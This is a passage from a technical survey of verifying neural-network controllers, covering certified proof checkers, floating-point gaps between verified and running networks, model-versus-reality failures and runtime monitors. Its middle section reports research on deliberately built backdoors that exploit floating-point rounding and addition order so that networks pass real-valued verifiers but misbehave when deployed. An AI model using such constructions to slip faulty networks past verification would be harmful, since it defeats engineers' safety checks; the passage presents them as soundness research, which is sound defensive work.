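A bug in the checker could make it accept a faulty certificate. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues therefore wrote a new checker in Imandra, which can both run a program and prove theorems about it (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, 2025). They proved that if the checker accepts a certificate, no assignment of values satisfies the query at the certificate's root.

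The proof is by induction on the tree. At a leaf, it uses the easier half of Farkas' lemma, that suitable multipliers rule out a solution. It does not need the harder half, that such multipliers exist whenever there is no solution, because Marabou supplies them. At a branching, the proof shows that any solution of the parent query would also solve one of the two child queries, so if neither child has a solution, neither does the parent. The checker uses exact arithmetic, so rounding cannot affect its answer.

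The researchers tried it on two sets of queries, one about a network with 137 ReLUs that predicts collisions between vehicles and the other about a robot controller with 32 ReLUs. They left out certificates of 5 megabytes or more. Both the Imandra checker and Marabou's built-in checker, which is written in C++, accepted all the rest.

| | Collision prediction | Robot controller |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates checked | 276 | 180 |
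| Marabou's average solving time | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Average checking time in C++ | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Average checking time in Imandra | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

Checking in Imandra took nearly five times as long as solving the query, and roughly 900 to 8,000 times as long as checking in C++. Desmartin and colleagues attribute most of the difference to exact arithmetic and to their use of lists, which are convenient in proofs but slow to search. A half-minute wait for a safety certificate is acceptable, but the delay could matter for larger networks.

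The theorem covers only ReLU networks. The researchers expect other piecewise-linear functions to be fairly easy to add, but Marabou cannot yet produce certificates for smooth functions such as tanh. The tests also excluded the lemmas about ReLU bounds described above, which Marabou needs for larger problems. The Imandra checker can process these lemmas, but the researchers have not proved that this part of the checker is correct.

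### The size of certificates

Each additional case makes a certificate larger. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) points out that the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. In practice, memory is often the first limit reached. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025), the older method ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries when given 16 gigabytes.

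Many of the stored lemmas are unnecessary. Isac and colleagues start at each contradiction, trace which lemmas it depends on, and delete the rest. They also use the slack in each sum to delete more lemmas. In the worked example, the sum for x ≥ 0 was −1. If the solver had known only that x was at most 1.5, the sum would have been −0.5, still a contradiction, so they could delete a lemma that improved the limit from 1.5 to 1.

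Across six sets of queries, the best method made certificates 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but Marabou took up to 20% longer to run. For ACAS Xu, the average certificate shrank from about 302,000 lists of multipliers to 53,000. The simplest version of the method eliminated all the memory failures. Some of those queries ran out of time instead, but completed certificates rose from 82 to 107.

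The largest networks in that study had 1,750 ReLUs, whereas the car's controller has more than 20,000 nodes. If all the nodes were ReLUs, Marabou would need about 40,000 equations, and a full list of multipliers for one leaf would take about 320 kilobytes. Fifteen such leaves would nearly reach the 5-megabyte limit of the Imandra tests. The controller has only two inputs, which may keep the number of cases low, and many multipliers may be 0. Still, training a smaller controller would be easier.

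### What a checked certificate does not cover

Even a perfect checker proves only that the constraints at the root of the tree have no solution. Three things must also be true before ψ follows:

- The constraints describe the network in the ONNX file. If the program that reads the file confused two weights, the certificate would be a valid proof about a different network.
- Preprocessing has not removed any solutions. Before its search starts, Marabou simplifies the query and tightens the limits on its variables. In the 2022 version, this happened before the certificate began.
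- The query is the right one. For the car, this means the two queries that Vehicle derived from ψ, and each needs its own certificate.

In the one-ReLU example, preprocessing would probably establish that y cannot exceed 1, so the solver would answer before splitting any cases and produce no certificate. Desmartin and colleagues had no certificates for some of their queries for this reason.

A verifier could realistically misread a specification. Until 2026, VNN-COMP used a version of the VNN-LIB format that had no precise syntax. According to Ladner and colleagues, each team wrote its own parser, and the parsers differed subtly. The new version has a formal grammar and shared parsers.

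An engineer can test the first two points by running the original network on random readings within the allowed range and substituting every neuron's value into the constraints at the root, except those that express the violation. The values should satisfy these constraints up to rounding. If weights were mixed up, an equation would fail almost every time, and if a limit were too tight, it would fail for some readings. The test could miss an error that affects only a tiny part of the range.

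### From certificates to Agda

The published link between Marabou and Agda does not yet use certificates. The interface file that Daggitt and colleagues published in 2026 relies on the answer in the proof cache, and Desmartin and colleagues list connecting their checker to Vehicle as future work. Some proof assistants already check certificates from general-purpose solvers. Desmartin and colleagues think their checker could be reproduced in Isabelle/HOL, Lean or Rocq, and formal proofs of Farkas' lemma already exist in Isabelle/HOL and Rocq.

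Agda could use a certificate in two ways. In the simpler one, the macro would call a verified checker and accept `safe` only if the certificate passed. Agda would still accept the property without an Agda proof, but a bug in Marabou's search could no longer make it accept a false one. The more ambitious way is to define `controller` in Agda as the actual network, prove the checker correct there, and run it during type-checking. The property would then be an ordinary theorem, but so far proof assistants can handle only small networks this way.

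Until such a link exists, the best independent check is a second solver that shares as little code as possible with the first. Agreement between α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT on the pooling networks was not evidence that their answers were right, because both used the same faulty library. Many solvers are designed for properties of the output alone, but the engineer can add a final layer to the network that computes y0 + 16x0 − 8x1, the expression in the car's queries.

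Because the car's controller has only two inputs, a computer can also test it very thoroughly. Readings spaced 0.01 apart from −3.25 to 3.25 give about 424,000 pairs, and the computer can run the network on all of them. If none violates ψ, any counterexample that Marabou missed must lie between these grid points. For a network with twenty inputs, a grid this fine would have more than 10^56 points, too many to test, so a certificate would be far more valuable.

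## Whether the verified network is the one that runs

Premise 5 of the combined argument is that the network in the car behaves like the solver's mathematical version of it, or at least closely enough for ψ to survive the difference. The word "network" covers four objects here:

| Object | Its numbers | What fixes its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| `controller` in Agda | Rational numbers | Its type and the imported property ψ, nothing else |
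| The function that Marabou reasons about | Real numbers | The weights and the ordinary laws of arithmetic |
| The ONNX file | Weights, usually 32-bit floating-point | A list of operators with their weights |
| The program in the car | Floating-point numbers or integers | The file, the software that executes it and the processor |

Marabou builds its equations from the ONNX file, and the hash in the proof cache identifies that file. The remaining questions are how Agda's rational numbers relate to Marabou's real numbers and how the file relates to the running program.

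### Rational numbers in Agda

Vehicle exports real numbers to Agda as rationals because Agda's standard library lacks an agreed representation of the reals. Daggitt and colleagues (2026) consider this sound as long as the network contains no transcendental operations, such as tanh.

For a ReLU network, the translation preserves everything the proof uses. Every finite floating-point weight is a fraction whose denominator is a power of 2. Sums, products and ReLUs of fractions are also fractions, so the network returns a rational output for every pair of rational readings, as the type in Agda requires. If ψ holds for all real readings, it also holds for all rational ones.

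The function tanh, a smooth S-shaped alternative to the ReLU, is irrational at every rational input except 0. No Agda function from rationals to rationals can therefore exactly represent a network that applies tanh to its output. This would matter little for ψ, which only requires the output to lie within a band, but it can make other properties false. For example, tanh equals 1/2 only at half the natural logarithm of 3, which is irrational, so the statement "some input gives the output 1/2" is true over the real numbers but false over the rationals. A user with such a network can export to Rocq, where Vehicle uses a library that includes the real numbers.

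Using rationals also has an advantage, because the program in the car computes with fractions too. The general theorem covers every function with property ψ, so it applies directly to that program, rounding included, if the program itself satisfies ψ. The induction doesn't assume that the controller is continuous or made of weighted sums.

### What an ONNX file leaves open

In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "implementation gap" for the difference between the network a solver verified and the one an engineer implemented. Part of this gap comes from converting networks trained in a library such as TensorFlow to ONNX, a step they describe as largely manual and unverified. A conversion error does no harm if the car runs the ONNX file, because Marabou checked that file, but it matters if the car runs the TensorFlow original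 or a version someone rewrote in C.

ONNX also lacks a formal semantics for its operators. In 2024 its documentation described convolution, the main operator in image networks, in a single sentence, and for some other operators it referred readers to libraries such as PyTorch. The intended function of a controller made of weighted sums and ReLUs is clear enough, but the file does not specify the order of the additions, and in floating-point arithmetic a different order can give a different result. The software that runs the file may split a sum across several processor cores, merge two layers into one, or switch between algorithms for the same operator.

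A working group in the ONNX community is drafting a profile of the format for safety-related systems. Cordeiro and colleagues called the profile "still embryonic" in early 2025. A precise definition of each operator would determine which real-valued function a file represents. Two machines would produce the same result to the last digit only if the software also fixed the precision and the order of operations.

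### Correct verdicts on networks that fail

A solver can be right about the real-valued network while the running program violates ψ. Consider the two-ReLU form of the ideal controller, 4 + 8b − 16a, where a = max(0, x0) and b = max(0, x1). Suppose a supplier adds 16,777,216 to x0 before the first ReLU and subtracts it again in the next layer. In real arithmetic this changes nothing, and Marabou would correctly report that ψ holds. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 plus any positive number below 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so the current reading is lost and the subtraction leaves 0. When the car has moved from 1 to 2, the controller should return −3, but in 32-bit arithmetic it returns 9. A development machine using 64-bit arithmetic would still return −3.

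Jia and Rinard reported the first systematic experiments in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020). They tested 32 images from each of two datasets with five of PyTorch's methods for computing a convolution, for a total of 320 cases. They changed each image's brightness until the solver MIPVerify could only just certify it, found the input closest to being a counterexample, and made tiny random changes to its pixels. In 82 cases, PyTorch classified the result differently, although MIPVerify had ruled this out. Of these cases, 32 involved a fast algorithm with larger rounding errors. MIPVerify also makes rounding errors, so the failures could come from the solver, the running network or both.

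In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) removed that ambiguity by testing a certifier that uses exact arithmetic and has a formal correctness proof. For three normally trained 32-bit networks, he found false certificates only for image changes of about 0.000002 or less. He found none among the test images at the usual distances. He then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelled the addition in the output layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found a nearby image that the running network classified differently. Similar changes to the other two networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates. A certifier using real arithmetic cannot distinguish the altered networks from the ordinary ones.

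In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity inserted detector neurons, which add up fixed constants, into a digit classifier that was right on 98.11% of test images. One detector adds 512 small numbers that total 2, then a huge number, then its negative. In that order, the result is 2. If the machine starts with the huge number, each small number is lost to rounding when it is added, and the result is 0. A result of 0 activates a backdoor that reduces accuracy to 0.11%.

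The researchers ran the order-sensitive networks in eight environments, which combined two software libraries, a CPU or a GPU, and batches of one or ten images. They also gave all the networks to eight verifiers in ten configurations, with the first 100 test images:

| Detector | Environments that opened the backdoor | Verifier configurations that found it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, 32-bit or 64-bit | Whichever precision the network targeted | 0 of 10 |
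| Order 1 | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Order 2 | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order 3 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

In PyTorch on a GPU, the Order 1 network had its normal accuracy when it processed ten images at a time but failed when it processed one at a time. A car's controller processes one pair of readings at a time, but an engineer would probably test it with large batches and could therefore miss the fault.

Marabou also reasons about the real-valued network, though it was not among the verifiers. The verifiers that missed a backdoor had no description of the environment in which the network would run, so their results may still be correct for the real-valued network. *No Soundness in the Real World* states that a range-based verifier is sound for a deployed network if it uses the same order of additions, precision and rounding as the deployment, and if these never vary. Engineers may have to determine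 the order of additions by measurement. *TAO* (2025), which presents a protocol for checking neural network computations, mentions FPRev, a tool that recovers the order a given machine uses.

The large failures all involve deliberately constructed weights. Rounding errors are usually tiny in an ordinarily trained network, but the proof still needs a bound on them.

### A margin for the running program

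Let h be the largest difference between the outputs of the running controller and the real-valued one over all allowed readings. In the Agda proof, the limits on the sensor errors, the controller's deviation and the wind shift already add up to exactly 3, so verifying the network at a tolerance of 1.25 leaves no margin for h.

The remedy is to have Marabou check ψ with a tolerance of 1.25 − h. The real-valued network then deviates from the ideal by less than 1.25 − h, and the running program adds at most h, so the program satisfies the original ψ. The worst case is again

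0.75 + (1.25 − h) + h + 1 = 3,

and the Agda proof stays as it is. With h = 0.01, the limits in Marabou's two queries move from 2.75 and 5.25 to 2.76 and 5.24.

Without this margin, a deviation of 1.2500001 could put the car a ten-millionth of a metre off the road. That distance is harmless, but the next reading could then exceed 3.25, and the theorem would no longer guarantee anything.

A ReLU network that satisfies ψ always has some slack. Its deviation is continuous on a closed square of readings, so it has a maximum, which is below 1.25. Marabou's answer does not include this maximum, so the engineer has to repeat the check at the smaller tolerance.

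The user can also put h into the Agda model. `Observation` would get a third field, `roundingError`, with a limit of 0.01, and `nextState` would add it to the controller's output. This makes the assumption visible in the theorem. It also covers machines that add numbers in varying order and so may return different outputs for the same two readings. No Agda function of the readings alone could represent such a machine.

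The same field can cover rounding in the software around the network. If that software stores the car's velocity as a 32-bit number, each update rounds it. These errors do not accumulate, because the next sensor readings reflect the car's actual velocity. But they grow with the velocity, which the theorem does not limit because the wind may strengthen forever. Up to 262,144 metres per second, the error of one update is below 0.008, so this rounding does not endanger a real car. However, no fixed margin covers every drive that the Agda theorem allows, so a proof about this software would need an upper limit on the wind speed.

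### How to bound h

In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, rounding changes the result of a single operation by at most one part in 2^24 (about 17 million), unless the result is extremely close to zero or too large to represent. For a sum of n products, the error is at most about n/2^24 times the sum of the products' absolute values. This limit holds whatever order the machine adds them in.

Murray extends this limit through the layers of a network. The error after each layer is at most the previous error multiplied by the most that the layer can magnify it, plus the layer's own rounding error. At each layer, the method first checks that no number can become too large to represent. It requires activation functions that involve no rounding, such as ReLU, so it excludes tanh. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but the Python program that applies it is unverified.

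The method is designed for classifiers, and its limits hold for all inputs within a given distance of a central input. The car's normalised readings form a square that fits inside such a region, so the same recursion could bound the rounding error of the car's network. The rounding error from the normalisation, (x + 4)/8, has to be added separately.

For the two-ReLU ideal controller, multiplying by 8 and 16 and dividing by 8 are exact in binary. Rounding errors from adding 4 to the two readings change the output by at most 0.0000007, and those from the additions in the last layer change it by at most 0.000001. So h is below 0.000002, and a margin of 0.01 is thousands of times larger than necessary.

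The limit is much weaker for wide layers. In a layer with 10,000 inputs, the error can reach 0.06% of the total size of the products, and later layers may magnify it. Some accelerators use 16-bit arithmetic to save time and memory, but the limit for such a layer is then many times the total, which makes it useless. At 32 bits, Murray's image classifiers lost little certified accuracy to the extra requirement, except on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

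Jia and Rinard warned against informal margins, such as verifying a network for changes of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999. They argued that complete solvers using floating-point arithmetic don't themselves provide a guarantee, and that the true error might be much larger than the margin. The repair for the car avoids both problems if h comes from a proof and a checker with exact arithmetic confirms Marabou's result.

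### Why testing does not bound h

An engineer could run the controller on a million random pairs of readings, in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, and record the largest difference between the outputs. The true h could be larger, because rounding errors do not vary smoothly from one input to the next. When Jia and Rinard changed a single pixel by up to a millionth, the outputs fluctuated irregularly, even though every ReLU stayed in the same case. A small error at two neighbouring readings therefore does not guarantee a small error between them. A million pairs is also a tiny fraction of the more than 700 trillion possible, since each of the car's two inputs can take roughly 28 million 32-bit values. Finally, the results apply only to the hardware, software and batch size used in the test.

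*TAO* combines proven rounding limits with thresholds based on percentiles of measured errors. These thresholds suit its purpose of deciding whether someone else ran a network honestly, but an error can exceed them. Murray obtains a guarantee by adding a proven limit on the error of the 64-bit run to the measured difference, but it covers only the input he measured.

Exhaustive testing would be an exception if the car's sensor reported only whole centimetres, because the roughly 424,000 pairs on a centimetre grid would then include every pair that ψ has to cover. An engineer could run all of them on the car's own computer and check ψ for each. If the program always returns the same output for the same readings, this would establish ψ for the running controller without Marabou or a value for h. The error from rounding to whole centimetres would have to fit within the sensor's error limit of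 0.25.

### Verifying the program or its integer version

Software verifiers can analyse a network's C code, including its floating-point arithmetic. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) show that this can reveal errors such as one in the activation function x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases as x grows, but whose 32-bit version returns 0.9375 at 15 and a slightly smaller number at 15.000003. The researchers wrote 912 test programs, from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters, and ran eight verifiers on them. On average, the verifiers gave correct verdicts for 11% of the programs and incorrect ones for 3%. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, so they probably cannot verify the three-layer car controller.

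Quantised networks replace floating-point numbers with integers, usually 8-bit ones. Integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as no sum overflows, which removes one source of disagreement between machines. But quantisation is much coarser than 32-bit rounding. If 256 levels cover the 8 metres from −4 to 4, each reading can be off by about 0.016 metres, which changes the ideal controller's output by up to 0.047. Storing the output in 8 bits adds about 0.038. So h is at least about 0.085 in the worst case, before counting any rounding of the weights. Marabou would then have to check a tolerance of about 1.16.

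Researchers can also verify a quantised network directly. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, existing methods describe its arithmetic bit by bit or use integer programming, and for some networks whose weights each take one of two values, the problem reduces to a Boolean formula. These methods need a different representation from Marabou's, which uses real numbers. Vehicle connects only to Marabou, so an engineer who wants to run an 8-bit controller has to bound h or find another way to bring the result into Agda.

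## Whether the model matches the road

Premise 6 of the combined argument is that the real wind, sensor and car behave as the model assumes. As *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) notes, a safety proof about a model carries over to a physical system only to the extent that the model is adequate. Agda and Marabou cannot establish premise 6, because both work only with formulas. Engineers have to support it with measurements, so they need to know what the model assumes.

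### What the car model assumes

| In the model | On a road |
|---|---|
| Time advances in steps of one second | Wind and steering act continuously |
| Every reading is within 0.25 m of the true position | Sensors drift and sometimes fail |
| The wind shifts by at most 1 m/s per step | A car leaving the shelter of a lorry meets the full wind at once |
| A correction takes full effect immediately | Steering and tyres need time to respond |
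| The car can reach any sideways velocity | Tyres and steering limit it |
| The wind carries the car along at the wind's own speed | Tyres resist most of the push |
| The car is a point | A car is nearly 2 m wide |

The assumption about tyres is pessimistic and does little harm. An engineer can read "wind speed" as the sideways drift the wind causes, and the theorem then applies as long as this drift changes by at most 1 m/s per step.

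The missing limit on velocity is more serious. With an exact sensor and an ideal controller, a wind that strengthens by 1 m/s every second for 100 seconds gives the modelled car a sideways velocity of about −100 m/s, or 360 km/h. No real car can do this, so the theorem implies nothing about a real car in that wind, although it still holds for the modelled car.

Trouble can start much earlier if the car's sideways velocity cannot exceed 10 m/s. With that limit, the same wind pushes the car to 4 metres at step 12, when the wind speed is only 12 m/s. Every observation up to then is valid, and every controller output is ideal.

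For simplicity, Daggitt and colleagues (2022) let wind speed and velocity grow without limit. An engineer could instead add a maximum wind speed H to the Agda model. The induction hypothesis keeps the position within 3 of zero and the sum of position, velocity and wind speed within 2 of zero, so the velocity always stays below H + 5. If the car can reach that velocity, its top speed never restricts it. The engineer would also have to check how quickly the car can change its velocity. When two successive readings are −3.25 and 3.25, ψ allows a correction of almost 11 m/s, which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver in a second.

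A delay does more damage than a speed limit. In the next table, the wind shifts by 1 m/s and then stays constant. The sensor is exact and the controller is ideal, but in the last column each correction takes effect one step late.

| Step | Position, immediate response | Position, one-step delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | −3 |
| 5 | 0 | −7 |

The delayed car swings across the road and off the other side, although its controller satisfies ψ. A better controller could not fully solve this, because with a one-step delay, two wind shifts occur before a correction acts, and the earlier one moves the car twice. The wind alone can therefore move the car 2 + 1 = 3 metres, which leaves no margin for sensor errors or the network's deviation. The car would need a faster response, a wider road or a calmer wind.

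The one-second steps are easier to defend, because the car also stays on the road between steps if the wind changes continuously and by no more than 1 m/s per second. The car starts each step within 3 of the centre, and in unchanged wind it would end the step within 2. After a fraction t of the step, it would have travelled a fraction t of the way between those two positions. The change in the wind adds at most t to its distance from the centre. That distance is therefore at most 3(1 − t) + 2t + t = 3, so the car is still on the road.

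This argument fails for short gusts. A wind of 8 m/s for half a second, followed by the opposite wind for half a second, averages zero. A model that records only averages shows no shift, but halfway through the step the car is 4 metres from where it started. Daggitt and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that differential equations would describe the car better than discrete steps, and their drug-dosing model in Rocq is continuous.

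The car's width is easy to include. A car 1.8 metres wide stays entirely on the road if its centre stays within 2.1 metres of the centre line. With the same wind and sensor, this tighter limit reduces the controller's tolerance from 1.25 to 0.35.

The sensor limit is hard to justify from statistics, because the theorem requires it to hold at every step. If 99.99% of readings are within 0.25 metres and the errors are independent, an hour's drive with 3,600 readings has a 30% chance of including at least one outside the limit.

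### Verified aircraft networks that allow collisions

The best-known case of an unsafe system whose networks had verified properties dates from 2022 and involves the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which advise an unmanned aircraft to turn left or right. These networks also served as test cases for Marabou's certificates. Researchers made them by compressing a lookup table by a factor of 1,000, and each has six layers of 50 neurons. Most work on them concerned properties of a single call to a network, for instance that it advises a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Such a property does not cover how the aircraft responds to the turn or what the network advises a second later.

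In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that the whole system avoids collisions. To simplify the task, they assumed perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and an aircraft that follows every instruction immediately. They divided all possible near-collisions (the aircraft within 500 feet of each other) into about 1.27 million groups. From each group they worked backwards second by second, keeping only earlier states in which the networks would have given the required command. If the search reached a state where the aircraft were still out of the system's range, they had found a path from a normal start to a near-collision.

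The researchers made the search finite by rounding the positions, speeds and headings that the networks received. They then replayed each failure on the original networks without rounding. Real failures usually turned up in less than a minute. In one of them, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back.

Random testing found far fewer of these cases. It found an average of 17 near-collisions per 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal altitude, and fewer than one per 15 million when the altitude difference was changing. In this second setting, Bak and Tran found a failure with the system's own aircraft flying at 964 feet per second, while the fastest it flew in any failure from 150 million random simulations was 343 feet per second. They proved safety for speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, but only for the version with rounded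 inputs.

These were prototype networks, so the result doesn't imply that any aircraft in service is unsafe. It also doesn't refute the combined argument, which requires a lemma connecting a property of the network to the safety of the system (premise 1). Nobody had proved that the single-call properties were enough to prevent collisions. Researchers still use the networks as a benchmark. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026), for example, tests its method on one of the single-call properties.

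### A verified racing car in a real hallway

In the racing-car study, the proof covered the whole system, but an assumption about the sensor failed. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, trained controllers for a small car that steers by LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser rays. They modelled the car's motion and the distance each ray should measure in a hallway with a right-angled turn. They then used the tool Verisig to check whether the car would stay at least 30 centimetres from the walls for seven seconds.

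They built twelve networks that used 21 rays, and Verisig verified ten of them. The researchers ran all twelve on the real car, ten times in each of two settings. In one they had covered most of the reflective surfaces, and in the other they left the hallway as it was. Adding up their results gives these totals:

| Networks | Runs without a crash, surfaces covered | Runs without a crash, hallway unchanged |
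|---|---|---|
| Ten verified | 90 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| Two not verified | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

When a laser ray is reflected away, the sensor reports no obstacle in that direction. The model did not include this fault. It was otherwise accurate, and over 90% of the rays that were not reflected away came within 5 centimetres of its prediction. Even so, one verified network crashed in all ten runs in the unchanged hallway.

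Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour when the surroundings resemble the model. The 90% success rate supports this only in part, because the two unverified networks did just as well in the covered hallway, though two networks are too few for a real comparison. A stronger finding came from simulation, where removing five rays near the turn produced crashes like the real ones. The researchers could therefore describe the fault but could not train a controller to withstand it.

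The training methods and the verifier date from 2019 or earlier, and newer ones might give better success rates. But a better verifier would not have prevented these crashes unless the model had accounted for missing rays.

### Proofs about continuous motion

Such failures can be addressed by proving safety for a richer model. In differential dynamic logic (dL), a model can combine program steps, such as choosing a new velocity v, with differential equations, such as one that makes the position change at the rate v. The formula [α]φ means that φ holds after every possible run of the model α. KeYmaera X is a proof assistant for dL.

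Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, introduce the logic with a very simple car. Its position p must stay above 0. The controller can set any velocity v, and it acts again within T seconds, though not at regular intervals. The model allows only velocities for which

p + Tv > 0.

Between two decisions the car moves in a straight line from p towards p + Tv. Both positions are positive, so every point in between is positive, and the next decision starts from a positive p. By induction, the car is safe at every moment, not only once per step, for any length of time.

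The inequality p + Tv > 0 is a control envelope, a description of all the actions that the proof permits. It has the same role as ψ in the cross-wind example. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, developed a method called VerSAILLE that connects such an envelope to a neural network:

1. A person proves in KeYmaera X that every controller within the envelope keeps the system safe.
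2. ModelPlex, a technique built on the same logic, turns the envelope into a formula that relates the state before a decision to the state after it.
3. A network verifier searches the states covered by the safety proof for one in which the network's decision violates the formula.

For the simple car with network N, the verifier searches for a p > 0 such that p + T·N(p) ≤ 0. If there is none, the safety proof applies to the network. Teuber and colleagues proved this implication as a general theorem.

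Formulas for realistic vehicles multiply unknowns together, because stopping distance depends on the square of the speed. Most network verifiers cannot handle such products, so Teuber and colleagues wrote NCubeV. NCubeV surrounds each curved boundary with straight ones, passes linear queries to an existing solver, and then checks any counterexample against the original formula.

Teuber and colleagues applied the method to networks for vertical collision avoidance, which advise a pilot to climb or descend. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) also describes these networks as proofs of concept inspired by an early prototype. Teuber and colleagues considered intruders in level flight and ran a separate analysis for each of eight previous instructions. The networks were safe in two cases, where the system had last told the pilot not to climb or not to descend. In each of the other six,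 NCubeV found between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of unsafe states. In one example, the network reverses an instruction to climb, and a near-collision follows six seconds later.

Another of their controllers, for an airship in gusty wind, did very well on average in simulations but was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space. Unlikely sequences of gusts could make it fail, and only the verification revealed this.

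Vehicle cannot yet pass non-linear properties to NCubeV because, according to Daggitt and colleagues (2026), existing non-linear solvers do not support version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB format, which Vehicle needs.

### The highway car and its simulator

The 2025 study by Prebet and colleagues applies the method to a car that must not hit another car in its lane. Their model allows for reaction times that vary up to a maximum T and for brakes that do not always deliver full power. The other car may brake as hard as physically possible at any moment.

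The safety condition compares stopping distances. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, the front car can brake at up to 9 m/s², and the rear car can rely on only 6 m/s². The front car may stop within 30²/(2 × 9) = 50 metres, while the rear car may need 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 metres. The rear car must therefore start at least 25 metres, plus one car length, behind the front car. A further term covers the distance the rear car travels before its next decision. The researchers proved in KeYmaera X that a car that follows these rules never collides, however long the trip.

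They then examined networks trained in highway-env, the simulator that came with the task. Prebet and colleagues' June 2025 slides report the results. The first network had two layers of 256 units and did not crash in 1,000 simulations. NCubeV took 3.6 hours to check it and found 14,917 regions of unsafe states. The researchers produced 538 actual crashes by starting from states sampled in these regions.

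The problem had not appeared in simulation because the other cars hardly ever braked. They followed a model designed for studying congestion, although the task's specification allowed hard braking. When the researchers made the front cars brake more often, the same network crashed in 99.6% of simulations.

The researchers trained a smaller network with emergency braking included, and it had no crashes in the new simulations. Verification still found 11,059 unsafe regions, and sampling from them led to thousands of crashes. Some of these happened even when the researchers replaced the network's choice with braking, although braking should have been safe according to the proof.

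This time the cause was the simulator's arithmetic. The simulator moves cars in small time steps instead of solving the equations of motion exactly. For example, a car that brakes from 20 m/s at 5 m/s² should stop after 40 metres. If a simulator takes ten steps per second and moves the car through each step at the speed it had when the step began, the car stops after 41 metres. In the study, whether a crash occurred could depend on the number of steps per second.

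The command "faster" also had different meanings in the specification and the simulator. The specification defined it as an acceleration. In the simulator, it raised a target speed, and the car slowed down if that target was still below its current speed.

Prebet and colleagues call such differences the model-to-simulation gap. They worked entirely in software, so the study does not test whether their model fits a real road. It does show that two descriptions of the same task can easily disagree, even when the task is driving in a single lane. A team that uses Vehicle faces the same risk if it trains its network in one simulator and proves safety for a different model. The verifier would detect a network that violates ψ, but it could not determine which description is closer to reality.

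### What a runtime monitor can restore

ModelPlex can generate a runtime monitor from a verified model. While the system operates, the monitor checks both the controller's decisions and the behaviour of the surroundings.

Monitoring the controller is very effective when a safe alternative exists. For the car in the cross-wind, the monitor could accept the network's output if it is within 1.25 of y − 2x and otherwise replace it with y − 2x. Any network, even an untrained one, satisfies ψ when combined with this rule. The Agda lemma then applies without Marabou, although the implementation of the rule must still be correct. The tool VeriPhy generates monitors of this kind with a proof that covers their machine arithmetic.

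In the highway simulations with frequent braking, a monitor reduced the crash rate from 99.6% to 0. Shielding, a related technique that removes unsafe actions and lets the network choose the best of the rest, had the same effect. In the default simulator, where the network had not crashed, monitoring lowered its average reward from 17.63 to 16.72, while shielding left it unchanged.

Prebet and colleagues say verification in advance is still useful because some systems have no obvious fallback and a verifier can find rare failures before anyone uses the network. Verification in advance also lets the network run without a monitor.

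Monitoring the surroundings is less powerful, since it can only detect that an assumption has already failed, and sensor error limits even that. For the cross-wind car, a monitor can estimate the latest wind shift from three successive sensor readings and the change in the car's velocity. The combined sensor errors can distort this estimate by up to 1 m/s. An estimate above 2 m/s therefore proves that some assumption has failed, but a real shift of almost 3 m/s can go undetected.

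Such a monitor can miss slow sensor drift. Suppose the error grows by 0.1 metres per second in still air, and the controller is ideal. From the second step on, every reading is exactly 0, while the car moves 0.1 metres further from the centre each second. It leaves the road after 31 seconds. A steady wind of 0.1 m/s would produce the same readings, so telling the two apart requires a second source of information, such as a camera that detects lane markings. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems that cannot measure everything, but such a monitor also relies on some limit on the sensor's error.

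Even a prompt alarm may come too late. If ice reduces the highway car's braking from 6 to 3 m/s², its stopping distance from 30 m/s doubles to 150 metres. A monitor can detect the weaker braking once the car starts to slow down, but the fallback is also to brake, and the proof that braking prevents a collision is based on 6 m/s². The monitor helps only if it detects the ice early enough for the car to increase its distance.

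### The dispute over world models

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a way to guarantee the safety of AI systems in general. Developers would supply a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on it are acceptable, and a proof that the AI system meets the specification in that model. The car proof has the same structure, with W as the world model and Φ as the specification. The world model can allow for uncertainty, as the car model does by covering every wind shift up to 1.

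Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that formal verification will not give strong guarantees about the physical world any time soon. He points out that proofs are about symbols, and that their practical value depends on models and measurements that are often unavailable. He doubts that anyone can model something as complex as human biology in enough detail to prove that an AI system's actions will not harm people.

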